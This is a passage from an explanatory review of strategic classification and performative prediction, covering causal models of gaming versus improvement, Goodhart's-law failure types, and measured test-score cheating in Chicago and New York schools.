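Miller and colleagues treat a person's response to a rule as an intervention in a causal graph. The graph contains the person's features, the decision and the true outcome Y, which is the goal G under another name. The *improvement* that a rule f brings about is the average outcome after people respond to it, minus the average outcome before:

I(f) = E_X E[ Y_{X := Δ(x, f)}({X = x}) ] − E[Y]

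- **x** stands for one person's original features, and **X** for the features as they vary across people.
- **Δ(x, f)** is what the person changes those features to in response to the rule.
- **Y_{X := Δ(x, f)}({X = x})** is the outcome this person would have with the new features, given that they started with the old ones.
- **E** is an average. The inner one covers everything unobserved about people who started at x, and the outer one covers all starting points.

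The starting point matters because people keep their hidden traits when they change their features. A pupil who cheats to raise a mark from 2 to 5 still knows no more than a pupil who earned a 2.

Miller and colleagues say a rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. This makes "gaming" a broad label, since it also covers a rule that nobody responds to. Because I(f) is an average, it can also hide losses for some people. If 60% of pupils respond to a new test by learning one point more and 40% give up and learn one point less, I(f) is 0.2, which counts as improvement. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for people with particular features, which would reveal this split if the two groups had started with different features.

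Miller and colleagues point out that responses are usually called "good" or "bad" according to whether they are good or bad for whoever runs the system, so the labels are not moral judgments. They also note that people can have legitimate reasons for wanting some control over a rule used to judge them.

### Rewarding a symptom

It is tempting to assume that a rule encourages gaming whenever it scores a *non-causal* feature, one that has no effect on the outcome. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample in which X causes Y and Y causes Z:

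X = noise, Y = X + noise, Z = Y + noise

Let X be how much a pupil reads, Y how much the pupil learns, and Z the pupil's mark. The authority rewards each point of Z with one unit and ignores X. Changing X by a and Z by b costs the pupil

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ determine how quickly the cost of each change rises. C₁₂ determines whether the cost of making both changes together is more or less than the sum of their separate costs. The pupil chooses a and b to maximize b minus the cost, which requires C₁₁a + C₁₂b = 0 and C₁₂a + C₂₂b = 1. If C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1, the solution is a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. Each unit of reading adds a unit of learning, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

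| C₁₁ and C₂₂ | C₁₂ | Change in reading (X) | Change in mark (Z) | Change in learning (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 |

In the top row, reading makes it easier to raise the mark, perhaps because pupils who read widely need less coaching. A pupil who raised only the mark would raise it by 0.8 and gain 0.4, while one who also reads more gains 0.625. In the bottom row, reading and coaching compete for the same evenings, so the pupil reads less. The same rule can therefore help, do nothing or do harm, depending on how reading affects the effort of raising the mark. Marks rise by 1.25 in both the best case and the worst, so an authority that watches only marks can't tell them apart.

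The example may be too pessimistic about rewarding marks. It counts the whole rise in Z as a loss for pupils, although more learning would have raised the mark somewhat anyway.

### Why designing such a rule takes causal knowledge

Suppose somebody owned a machine that could always design a good rule. Its owner enters the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, along with the cost of each change. The machine returns a rule with I(f) above zero, or reports that none exists. Miller and colleagues proved that such a machine could also discover causal structure:

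1. Start with the *skeleton* of a causal graph, which shows the lines between variables but not which way the arrows point.
2. Choose a line, say between M and G. Tell the machine that G is the outcome, that changing M is free, and that changing anything else costs more than any decision is worth.
3. If M causes G, some change to M will raise G, so the machine returns a rule. If G causes M, no change to M can affect G, so the machine reports failure.
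4. Repeat this for every line. Each one takes a single use of the machine.

Designing rules that induce improvement is therefore at least as hard as finding the directions of the causal arrows. In the opening example about learning and marks, G → M and M → G produced identical records. The machine would have to return a rule for one and report failure for the other, and no method can do that from those records alone.

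The proof assumes that the graph has no loops or hidden common causes, that every variable stays within limits, and that people respond roughly as well as they can. It also assumes that wherever V causes W, some way of setting V raises the average of W. This last assumption fails if, for example, Y is X multiplied by a random number that averages zero, because changing X then alters the spread of Y but not its average. Miller and colleagues show that the assumption holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

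They say these are "not hardness results per se", since an experiment can often determine the direction of a causal arrow when records can't. The imaginary machine is also more powerful than an authority needs, because it has to work for every outcome and every set of costs. An authority that finds one good rule by chance learns only that something people changed in response affects the outcome.

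A second result concerns the cost function in Milli and colleagues' proof about the social burden, which assumed that changes have a cost only if they make someone a more promising candidate. In causal terms, a cost function like this already contains the causal knowledge. In a simple linear model with ten features, an authority could learn which features matter, and in which direction, from the twenty costs of raising and lowering each feature by one unit. If both costs are zero, the feature has no effect on the outcome. If only raising it has a cost, more of it is better.

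### Using the rule as an experiment

A decision-maker can also learn by trying out rules. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, point out that people respond to whatever rule is in force, so each new rule works as an intervention.

In the paper's main example, a car insurer can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or hold a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accidents directly. People who buy a car drive more defensively to protect it, which adds 2 to their safety. People who learn to ride a motorcycle gain 1 from understanding how riders behave, but lose 2 by becoming more reckless.

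The insurer first measures average safety with no rule. It then rewards one visible feature at a time and measures the change.

| Feature rewarded | Does the feature itself make people safer? | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | No | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | No | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Yes | −1 |

The best linear rule weights each feature in proportion to its value in the last column, so it rewards owning a car twice as strongly as it penalises the licence. If the overall size of the weights is fixed at 1, this rule raises safety by about 2.24, compared with 2 for rewarding car ownership alone. With three visible features, the insurer needs four rounds, which it can run at the same time on separate groups of customers without knowing that defensive driving is involved.

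In this example, rewarding a true cause does harm, while rewarding a feature with no effect of its own does good. The example also separates three aims. If the aim is safer driving, the feature to reward is car ownership. If the aim is to predict accidents, it helps to know who drives a minivan, because many minivan drivers are cautious parents. If the aim is to estimate the true effect of each feature, the licence should get weight. Shavit and colleagues say that a single rule can serve all three aims if every cause is visible. By their own formula, this isn't true in general, because the rule that improves outcomes most gives extra weight to features that are easy to change.

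Experimenting makes decisions less accurate while it lasts, and the decision-maker must wait for the outcomes. Shavit and colleagues think their methods suit short-term creditworthiness better than long-term professional success. An education authority that cares what children remember ten years later would have to wait ten years, even if it tried all its rules at once in different schools.

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) also recovers causal effects from people's responses to assessment rules, using the rules as instrumental variables. Suppose a university gives more weight to an entrance test, and applicants' average score rises by 2 points and their later grades by 1. If the new weight affected grades only through the score, each extra point on the test raises later grades by 0.5. The car insurer couldn't use this method, because rewarding car ownership also changed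 how people drove.

### Accuracy and improvement are different aims

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) argue in *Causal Strategic Classification* that earlier causal work conflated the fact that outcomes can change with the goal of improving them. A lender that only wants accurate predictions still has to account for outcomes getting better or worse.

People's responses to a decision rule can change the data in two ways. If a lender uses a feature that merely correlates with repayment, borrowers who change it keep their old chance of repaying, so the relation between the feature and repayment changes. If the lender uses only causes of repayment, and these are independent of the causes it can't see, a borrower who moves to a new value has the same chance of repaying as people who were already there. The relation between features and repayment then stays the same, and only the mix of borrowers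 changes. A school example shows why independence matters. Suppose pupils who study five hours a week also tend to have more help at home. A pupil who goes from three hours to five will probably do worse than those who were at five all along, because studying longer doesn't bring more help at home.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method uses both kinds of feature. It estimates how outcomes will change and improves the estimate over ten rounds of deployment. They tested it on real card-fraud and spam data, with simulated responses and outcomes.

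| Method | Accuracy, card fraud | Accuracy, spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Expects only gaming | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Expects gaming and changed outcomes | 87.8% | 92.7% |

In the spam test, one feature was altered so that increasing it helped within the range of the original data and hurt beyond it. The method that assumed only gaming moved 7.2% of cases from a good outcome to a bad one, even though its own estimate of its accuracy was 91.2%.

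In the card-fraud test, the most accurate method improved outcomes the most, by 12 percentage points, but left users worst off on average. Their average benefit minus the cost of changing their features was −0.65, compared with −0.16 under the method that expected only gaming and +0.25 under the one that ignored responses. These averages count an acceptance as +1 and a rejection as −1, so they can be negative even though nobody spent more on changing their features than the better decision was worth to them.

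### When to use only causal features

A version that used only causal features also improved over the ten rounds, but much less than the full method. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) identifies when such a restriction has no downside.

One of their examples can be adapted to university admissions. Applicants' preparation is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and half of them have a talent that the university can't observe. Talented applicants will pass the course if their preparation is at least −0.5, while the others need at least 0. Talented applicants tend to submit better portfolios, but improving a portfolio doesn't make anyone more likely to pass.

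Suppose the university ignores portfolios and accepts everyone with preparation of at least 0. Applicants will spend up to 0.5 on getting in, and each unit of preparation costs 1, so everyone who starts at −0.5 or above reaches at least 0. With that much preparation, they pass whether or not they have talent. Those who start lower don't get in, and they would have failed if they had. The university accepts 75% of applicants and makes no mistakes.

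The rule also still works when applicants have a larger budget. When applicants could only game, a bar at 7 was right only if nobody would add more than two points to their score. Here, anyone who makes the extra effort to reach the bar becomes qualified in the process. Góis and colleagues prove that some causal-only rule makes no errors, for any budget above a certain size, provided that the hidden factor matters only within a limited range and everyone in that range has a large enough budget to leave it.

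Using the portfolio can reduce errors when budgets are smaller. If applicants will spend only 0.2, the causal rule wrongly rejects 7.5% of them, all talented people who couldn't reach the bar. The best straight-line rule that also counts the portfolio misclassifies about 6.3%. This advantage ends abruptly at a budget of one third, above which the best such rule gives the portfolio no weight.

A decision-maker often has only records from before anyone responded to the rule, and the hidden factor matters everywhere. Góis and colleagues show that in this setting the prediction error of a causal-only rule is bounded, while the error of a rule that uses every feature can grow without limit as people change the non-causal ones. In their simulations, the causal-only rule did far better when the non-causal feature was much easier to change, and slightly worse when the causal feature was much easier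 to change.

They also qualify the earlier finding that anticipating gaming places a burden on the people subject to a rule. In the admissions example, suppose a place is worth 0.5, but accepted students who fail the course lose an amount L. A university that doesn't anticipate responses accepts about 87% of applicants, and some of those accepted fail. A university that anticipates responses and their causal effects accepts 75%, and none of them fail.

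| University | Accepted | Accepted but fail | Applicants' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 87% | 16% | about 0.38 − 0.16L |
| Anticipates them | 75% | 0% | 0.31 |

If failing does them no harm, applicants prefer the university that ignores their responses. If L is above 0.43, they are better off on average with the stricter one, although a student who fails still comes out slightly ahead as long as L is below 0.5. Some applicants therefore lose under the stricter university, because they would have got in and failed but now get nothing. Horowitz and Rosenfeld found that users did worse, but their measure of welfare leaves out any later harm from a wrongly favourable decision.

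### When gaming is cheaper

Even a decision-maker who knows the whole causal graph may be unable to induce improvement. Suppose an hour of learning and an hour of cheating add the same amount to a score, and the decision-maker sees only the score. If an hour of cheating is easier than an hour of learning, everyone who tries to raise their score will cheat, wherever the passing score is set. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) describes this as a fundamental problem for one-off decisions without subsidies or other outside help. The pupils who read more in Miller and colleagues' example avoided this problem because reading made it easier to raise their marks, whereas here neither activity makes the other easier.

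Repeated decisions can change the calculation because skills last and a faked score has to be faked again. According to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), a person never chooses improvement, whatever the rule, if

(1 − βγ) × cost of improvement > cost of gaming

where β is how much the person values the next period relative to this one, and γ is the share of a skill that lasts until then. If improvement costs 1 per point, gaming costs 0.4 and β is 0.9, a skill that keeps 80% of its value has an effective cost of 0.28, and a good rule may be able to encourage it. If the skill keeps only half its value, the effective cost is 0.55 and no rule can.

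Huang and colleagues study a ladder of tests with rising difficulty and rewards, where people can move up, move down or stay put. If each test is only a little harder than the last, someone who never cheats can do better in the long run than someone who never learns, even though cheating is easier at every step. Under other designs, cheating works better, and completely unqualified people reach very high levels.

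*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) finds that the best response to a rule is computationally hard to calculate for someone unsure both about the rule and about how strongly the features affect one another. The calculation becomes manageable if they are unsure about only one of these.

### Can a model do without the split?

Shrivastava and colleagues object that dividing features into causal and non-causal takes knowledge that decision-makers often lack. They assume instead that the observed relation between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features, so no one has to label any feature. If 40% of people with an applicant's original features are qualified, and 70% of people with the new ones are, an applicant who was unqualified becomes qualified with a probability of (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 50%.

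This makes the problem much easier. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the number of examples a decision-maker needs to learn a good linear rule is roughly proportional to the number of features. With a single feature, the best bar is at least as high as the ordinary bar and no higher than the one that suits pure gaming. They also prove that a decision-maker who can't estimate the relation should use the rule designed for pure gaming, because it does at least as well as the ordinary one. On US census income data, their method had an error of 6.4%, against 19.5% for a method designed for pure gaming.

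But the assumption is a strong causal claim. Miller and colleagues had noted that researchers who posit a fixed function from features to true quality are using the strongest possible causal model, in which the features fully determine the outcome. Shrivastava and colleagues allow for chance, but they still assume that changing a feature has the whole effect its correlation suggests. When learning causes marks, children with a mark of 2 average 1.2 on learning, so this method would predict 1.2 for a child whose teacher had simply written in a 2, when the right answer is 0. The income test couldn't have exposed such an error, because it used the same assumed relation to generate the outcomes after people responded. Shrivastava and colleagues list causal models that separate improvement from gaming as future work.

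Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* that an exam score is neither causal nor non-causal in itself, since a student can raise it by studying or by paying someone else to sit the exam. They also object that people in causal models can set a feature to any value their resources allow, whereas students don't know what score their effort will bring.

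In their model, unqualified people either cheat or try to improve. Cheaters get a score drawn at random from qualified people's scores, unless the decision-maker catches them. Those who try to improve have some chance of becoming qualified, and if they fail, their scores still rise slightly. If the chance of improving successfully and the chance of catching a cheater add up to at least 1, raising the threshold always leads more people to cheat. If they add up to less than 1, cheating first increases and then declines as the threshold rises.

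Xie and colleagues applied this to American credit scores, using invented costs and assuming that attempts to improve succeed 30% of the time and cheating is detected 50% of the time. Under a rule that didn't account for how borrowers would respond, 33% of unqualified white borrowers and 51% of unqualified Black borrowers would cheat. A rule that did account for it reduced these shares to 21% and 28%. Giving successful improvement 1.5 times its usual weight lowered the approval threshold, and cheating fell to 14% and 16%, at a small loss to the lender.

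The complaint about labels is a fair objection to labelling features, but not to causal models. Xie and colleagues make their point with a causal graph in which two hidden variables affect the score but only one affects the outcome. Shavit and colleagues' model already allows for this, because its actions can change visible and hidden features together. The chance that effort makes someone qualified is also a causal quantity. Xie and colleagues propose estimating it with controlled experiments, and cite Miller and colleagues on why these are necessary.

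Their complaint about foresight is harder to answer. Miller, Shavit, Góis and their colleagues all describe people who choose a change in their features and get exactly that change. A student who pays for a year of lessons gets only a chance of a higher score, and could learn more but still get the same mark.

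## Which of the four failures strategic classification captures

Hardt and colleagues presented gaming as an instance of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi identify three kinds of attempt to formalise the law, and one kind is models like Hardt and colleagues', in which people alter their data before a regulator makes a prediction. But Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four failures, and the original strategic classification game represents only adversarial failure well. Matching the game to the taxonomy is a matter of interpretation, because Hardt and colleagues wrote before the taxonomy existed and Manheim and Garrabrant do not mention strategic classification.

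### Adversarial failure

In the game, an applicant knows the rule, wants a place and spends resources to change the features that the rule uses. This is the most familiar form of adversarial failure, and unlike the taxonomy, the game provides a way to calculate its size. In the earlier example, doubling the value of a place would raise the number of points applicants are willing to add from two to four. Campbell had no unit for how heavily people use an indicator, but the value of a decision divided by the resources needed to add a point comes close to one.

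The game leaves out some important adversaries, including the person who records the number. Its applicants change their own features, at their own expense, to get a decision about themselves. A teacher who raises a pupil's mark doesn't fit this description. The model can be stretched to cover the teacher by treating teacher and pupil as one player, and the New York teachers who raised marks to just above the pass mark behaved much as the theory predicts. But nothing similar works for a police officer who doesn't write down a complaint. The officer leaves a case out of the data without changing any feature, whereas the game assumes a fixed population in which the authority judges everyone.

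For the same reason, the game can't represent the deputy who filters a shortlist or the contractor who accepts only the lowest scorers. Players can change cases but not filter them, so the difference matters here, though Manheim and Garrabrant thought it might not.

Strategic classification also leaves out adversaries who want to harm the decision-maker. Earlier researchers had modelled problems such as spam filtering as zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues set this approach aside because both sides can do well, as when a good student gets into a good college. That is reasonable for admissions, but it means that nobody acts just to make the decision-maker choose badly. Applicants who would already be accepted do nothing, and nobody tampers with the past examples from which the decision-maker learns.

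The game also has no equivalent of accidental steering, as when the four teachers each set a sensible amount of homework and together set too much. An applicant's best response depends on the rule and the applicant's own costs, not on what other applicants do.

### Does the true label stay fixed?

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "causal failure" only for failures that result from the decision-maker's own interventions. In strategic classification, the decision-maker only publishes a rule, and the applicants intervene. The mechanism can still be the same, because an applicant may raise the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the goal.

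Researchers disagree about how the original game handles this. Horowitz and Rosenfeld say that it holds people's true labels, such as "qualified", fixed, as do Shrivastava and colleagues. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues left outcomes unchanged in their simulations and called this the convention.

Miller and colleagues read the same work differently. Hardt and colleagues assume a "true classifier" h that gives the correct answer for every possible set of features. Miller and colleagues treat this as the strongest possible causal model, in which anyone who acquires the features of a qualified person becomes qualified.

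These readings give very different results in the applicant example, where scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and an applicant who scores at least 5 is qualified.

| Bar | Wrong decisions if labels stay fixed | Wrong decisions if the score determines quality | Share qualified afterwards if the score determines quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 70% |
| 6 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

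If labels stay fixed, half the applicants are qualified whatever the authority does, and 7 is the best bar. If the score determines quality, all three bars are equally accurate, but only 7 doesn't lead anyone to become qualified. An authority that wrongly assumed everyone was gaming could therefore choose 7, see that all its decisions were correct, and never learn that a lower bar would have produced more qualified people.

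The payoff in the original game mostly settles the question. The authority succeeds when its decision about an applicant's *new* features matches the correct answer for the *original* ones:

Pr[ h(x) = f(Δ(x)) ]

Here f is the published rule and Δ(x) is what the applicant changes x to. The game never applies h to Δ(x), so in the game, changing the features doesn't change the label. The example of the attic full of unread books also makes sense only if buying books doesn't make a child a better student.

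Miller and colleagues' reading fits h better when h is considered alone, and it also fits other research they discuss. For example, Haghtalab and colleagues use a function of this kind to look for rules that improve people as much as possible, which makes sense only if changing people's features also changes their quality.

The first reading rules out improvement and the second rules out gaming, but the causal extension allows for both. A rule's measure of improvement, I(f), is positive if the rule leads families to set up quiet study rooms, and zero if it leads pupils to copy a model essay or get somebody to change their marks.

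This is closer to Garrabrant's original idea of causal failure than to the 2018 definition. Under the 2018 definition, the study rooms count as a failure, but I(f) measures only the extra learning, not the lost correlation. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method covers some of what I(f) misses because it also estimates how the relation between features and outcomes will change.

### Extremal and regressional failure

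A reward can push people into a range where the decision-maker has no data. In the homework example, the authority surveyed schools that assigned at most 2 hours a week. If it then pays schools for each extra hour, some may assign 16, and the authority can't tell from its survey whether that much homework helps.

In the original game, this lack of data can't cause a wrong judgment about anyone's quality, because the authority needs correct answers only for people's original features, and its examples come from the same population. But the authority also needs to know what unusual changes cost, so an extremal failure could still occur in the cost function. If it estimated costs from small changes and large ones turned out to cost much less than expected, it would set its threshold too low.

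The problem is harder to avoid in the causal versions, because the outcome depends on the new features. Shrivastava and colleagues let people move outside the range of the original data, but they assume that raising a feature never lowers anyone's chance of being qualified, so responding to a rule can't make anyone less qualified. The homework curve violates this assumption, because the benefit rises up to 10 hours and then falls. Horowitz and Rosenfeld built a similar reversal into their spam test, so a causal model can represent extremal failure. But a decision-maker who has only the original records can't tell where the reversal will come.

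Regressional failure requires noise, and the original game has none, since two applicants with the same features are either both qualified or both unqualified. Miller and colleagues add noise through unmodelled causes, while Shrivastava and colleagues assign a probability of being qualified to applicants with each set of features. In both cases the noise exists before anyone responds to the rule.

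Gaming can add more noise if some people can do it more easily than others. Suppose raising a score by one point takes one group of applicants 0.5 units of effort and another group 1 unit, and the bar is at 6. Among applicants who score exactly 6, those in the first group started at 5 on average and those in the second at 5.5. The same score therefore indicates different starting scores, for reasons unrelated to ability. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this when they write that an adversary can worsen the regressional failure that is always present.

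| Failure | Original game | Causal versions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Yes, when people pay to change their own features | The same |
| Causal | Only as gaming that leaves the goal unchanged | Yes |
| Extremal | Only through mistaken costs | Possible, but some models assume it away |
| Regressional | No noise, unless people's gaming costs differ | Yes, mostly from noise that was already there |

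### Campbell's two effects

The original game represents indicator corruption only as wrong decisions, which is narrower than what Campbell meant. With the bar at 7, every decision is correct, but gaming raises the average score from 5 to 5.2 without making anyone better qualified. The authority has allowed for this, but the higher average would mislead a researcher comparing this year's applicants with last year's, and Campbell worried about this kind of damage to a time series.

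Process corruption cannot occur in the original game, because nobody's true quality changes. It can occur in Miller and colleagues' model, where I(f) is negative if, for example, coaching for marks takes time away from reading. A negative I(f) represents process corruption well, though Miller and colleagues do not interpret it that way or cite Campbell.

Their broad use of "gaming" also obscures it, because the word covers both a rule that only wastes pupils' time and one that makes them learn less. It would be clearer to keep "gaming" for responses that leave the outcome unchanged and to call a negative I(f) "process corruption".

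Even with that change, I(f) would cover less than Campbell's idea. It measures outcomes only for the people being judged, but the harm may fall on others, as it did on suspects when detectives wanted higher clearance rates. The result also depends on what the decision-maker includes in the outcome. If an authority counts only arithmetic, a school that drops music to teach more arithmetic will appear to have improved.

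### Performative prediction

*Performative prediction* is a more general framework for predictions that change what they predict, whether or not anyone is gaming them. If a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise.

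Let θ stand for the settings of a prediction model. Perdomo and colleagues introduce a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using the model with those settings. They then measure the model's average error on the data it helps to produce, which they call the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the model's error on them. Because θ affects both the predictions and the data, there are two ways to reduce the error. In their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these *learning* (fitting current data better) and *steering* (pushing the data towards something easier to predict).

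The following example, adapted from a coin-flipping example by Perdomo and colleagues, shows the difference. Suppose 70% of strong pupils and 30% of struggling pupils would normally pass a course. A school starts telling teachers each pupil's predicted chance of passing, and the teachers give more attention to pupils who are expected to pass. For every 10 percentage points that a prediction is above or below 50%, the pupil's real chance moves 2 points in the same direction.

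A model trained on the old records predicts a 30% pass rate for struggling pupils, and 26% of them pass. The school retrains the model, which now predicts 26%, and about 25.2% pass. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the pass rate both settle at 25%. The model is now *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. But it isn't *performatively optimal*, because another model has a lower performative risk.

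| Model | Prediction for struggling pupils | Share who pass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old records | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model underestimates struggling pupils and, by symmetry, overestimates strong ones. It still has the smallest error because its exaggerated predictions steer pupils towards more certain results, which are easier to predict. Struggling pupils do worse under all three models than they did without predictions, and worst under the most accurate one. The predictions have therefore corrupted the process for these pupils without anyone gaming it.

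Strategic classification is a special case of this framework, in which D(θ) is the original population after everyone has made their best response. The best rule in Hardt and colleagues' game is then the performatively optimal one.

Performative prediction also covers some cases that the strategic classification game leaves out. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. They argue that performative prediction is more than a repackaging of Goodhart's law, since nobody in this example has deliberately manipulated a measure. In Manheim's terms, the example is accidental steering. They also describe distribution maps in which a model changes the proportions of two groups in the data but leaves the members of each group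 unchanged. Such a map could represent a filtered shortlist, or a police force that stops recording some complaints.

### When retraining works

Many organisations deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this leads to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

In this condition, ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes, β limits how quickly the slope of the error function can change, and γ measures how sharply that function curves upward around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the school example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 5 percentage points to 1 and then to 0.2.

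If the data change too much in response to a model, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues tested this on 18,357 credit records, with simulated borrowers who could change three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but did not when they were easy enough to change.

Retraining can also settle on a poor model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give its owner a reason to doubt it.

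A cleverer method than retraining may not help. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which no fast method is known. (There is a very narrow range just above 1 where fast methods still work.)

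This proof does not apply to the standard version of strategic classification, which has more structure. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that finding a stable rule may be easier there, but they leave the question open. They did prove that it is hard to find a rule that the authority cannot improve by changing its decision about a single set of features. Hardt and colleagues had already shown that the best rule can be hard to find, and this result means that settling for a locally best one doesn't remove the difficulty.

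### What the framework leaves out

Performative prediction is general because it does not specify why the data change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that it relies on assumptions about how smoothly the data respond, whereas other models describe what people want.

Suppose two cities start using the same model, and marks rise equally in both while graduation rates stay the same. In the first city pupils learned exam tricks, and in the second teachers altered the marks. The same distribution map could describe both cities, but neither authority could use it to predict what would happen if it began to audit teachers, because audits would change the map in the second city but perhaps not in the first.

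A second omission matters more for Campbell's law. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case where nobody uses a model, so their framework can't define the effect of introducing one. Campbell's claim that using an indicator makes an activity worse requires comparing the activity with and without the indicator. Strategic classification does include a population from before anyone responded, which I(f) uses as the baseline.

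In the basic framework, the same model also always produces the same data, whether people have known about it for a week or ten years. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions in which people adapt gradually. If half of those who haven't yet adapted do so in each round, 87.5% will have adapted after three rounds. Gradual adaptation is closer to how teachers or police officers presumably learn to work around a new target.

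All these models depend on outcomes being recorded honestly. Suppose a police force uses an algorithm to predict which burglaries its detectives will clear, and the detectives obtain false confessions in the cases where it predicts success. The recorded outcomes would then match the predictions, and the performative risk would fall. To represent this, a model would need to separate the true outcome from the recorded one and give the record-keeper a stake in what is recorded.

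Researchers outside machine learning may have come closer. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018), for example, draws on Campbell, on Manheim and Garrabrant, and on studies of school testing and academic publishing. In both fields, the people under pressure often help produce the numbers.

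## How much distortion has been measured in real decision systems

People who falsify a number usually hide having done so, so researchers have to compare the number with something else, such as a second test under supervision, a survey of patients, or the smooth curve that honest scores tend to follow. Such comparisons exist for schools, hospitals, ambulances and welfare offices. In most of them, heavy use of the indicator corrupted it, but the amount of distortion varied widely, and sometimes the same pressure also improved the service.

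### Altered answers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test, in Chicago's public schools. They had each pupil's answer to each question for more than 35,000 classes between 1993 and 1999, but they didn't have the answer sheets, so they couldn't look for erasures.

Cheating should produce a jump in scores that doesn't last, because pupils whose teacher corrected their answers know no more than before. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by their average gain, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and calculated

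(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and whose pupils rank 0.05 the next year scores 1.8, while a class that ranks 0.5 in both years scores 0.5.

Cheating should also produce unusual patterns of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, so half of a weak class might give identical answers to five hard questions in a row. Some pupils may get the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

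Either sign can appear without cheating, but in honest classes the two are almost unrelated, so Jacob and Levitt could estimate cheating from how often they appeared together. Suppose 50 classes out of 1,000 have strange answers, and 5% of the remaining classes have a jump that doesn't last. Chance alone would give two or three classes with both signs. If 15 classes have both, about 12 of them probably cheated.

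Jacob and Levitt estimated that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of four tests each year, depending on how extreme a class's results had to be to count. The true rate is probably higher. When they altered the data themselves, giving half of a class six extra correct answers in a row, their method detected fewer than 60% of the cases. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, it detected 4%. But the method rarely flagged honest teachers. An excellent teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class had a 2% chance of being flagged as a cheat.

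In spring 2002 the school system let researchers check their method for detecting cheating by teachers. It retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating.

| Classes | Gain on the ordinary test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating (reading) | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but normal answers (reading) | 20.6 | 21.1 |
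| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Gains are measured in the test's own points, starting from the previous spring. The suspected classes lost more than half of their gain, while the classes that seemed to have good teachers kept all of theirs.

This is indicator corruption or, in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, adversarial failure by manipulating the metric. Even if its true rate were twice the highest estimate, almost nine in ten classes would still have had honest answers.

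Cheating also increased in Chicago's lower-scoring classes when the stakes of the tests rose. Before 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The school system then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and to make pupils in some grades repeat the year if they scored too low. In classes one standard deviation below average, the two policies together added about 1.1 percentage points to the rate of cheating on any one test, as much as the average rate for all classes. Cheating did not increase in classes with average or better pupils, who had little to fear from either policy.

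This finding supports Campbell's claim that corruption grows with use, but only for people who expected the decision to go against them. The threat of closure and restaffing was apparently enough to cause the corruption, because the city did not carry it out at any elementary school on probation during those years.

### New York's missing 64s

Teachers used to raise marks on New York's high school exit exams to just above the pass mark, and the distribution of scores can be used to estimate how often. A score of 65 in five core subjects earned a pupil the standard diploma, and for older cohorts 55 earned a lesser one. Honest scores should form a fairly smooth curve, with about as many pupils at 64 as at 65. Suppose honest marking would put 100 pupils at each score, but 60 are recorded at 64 and 140 at 65. Teachers then probably raised the scores of 40 of the 100 pupils who would have just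 failed.

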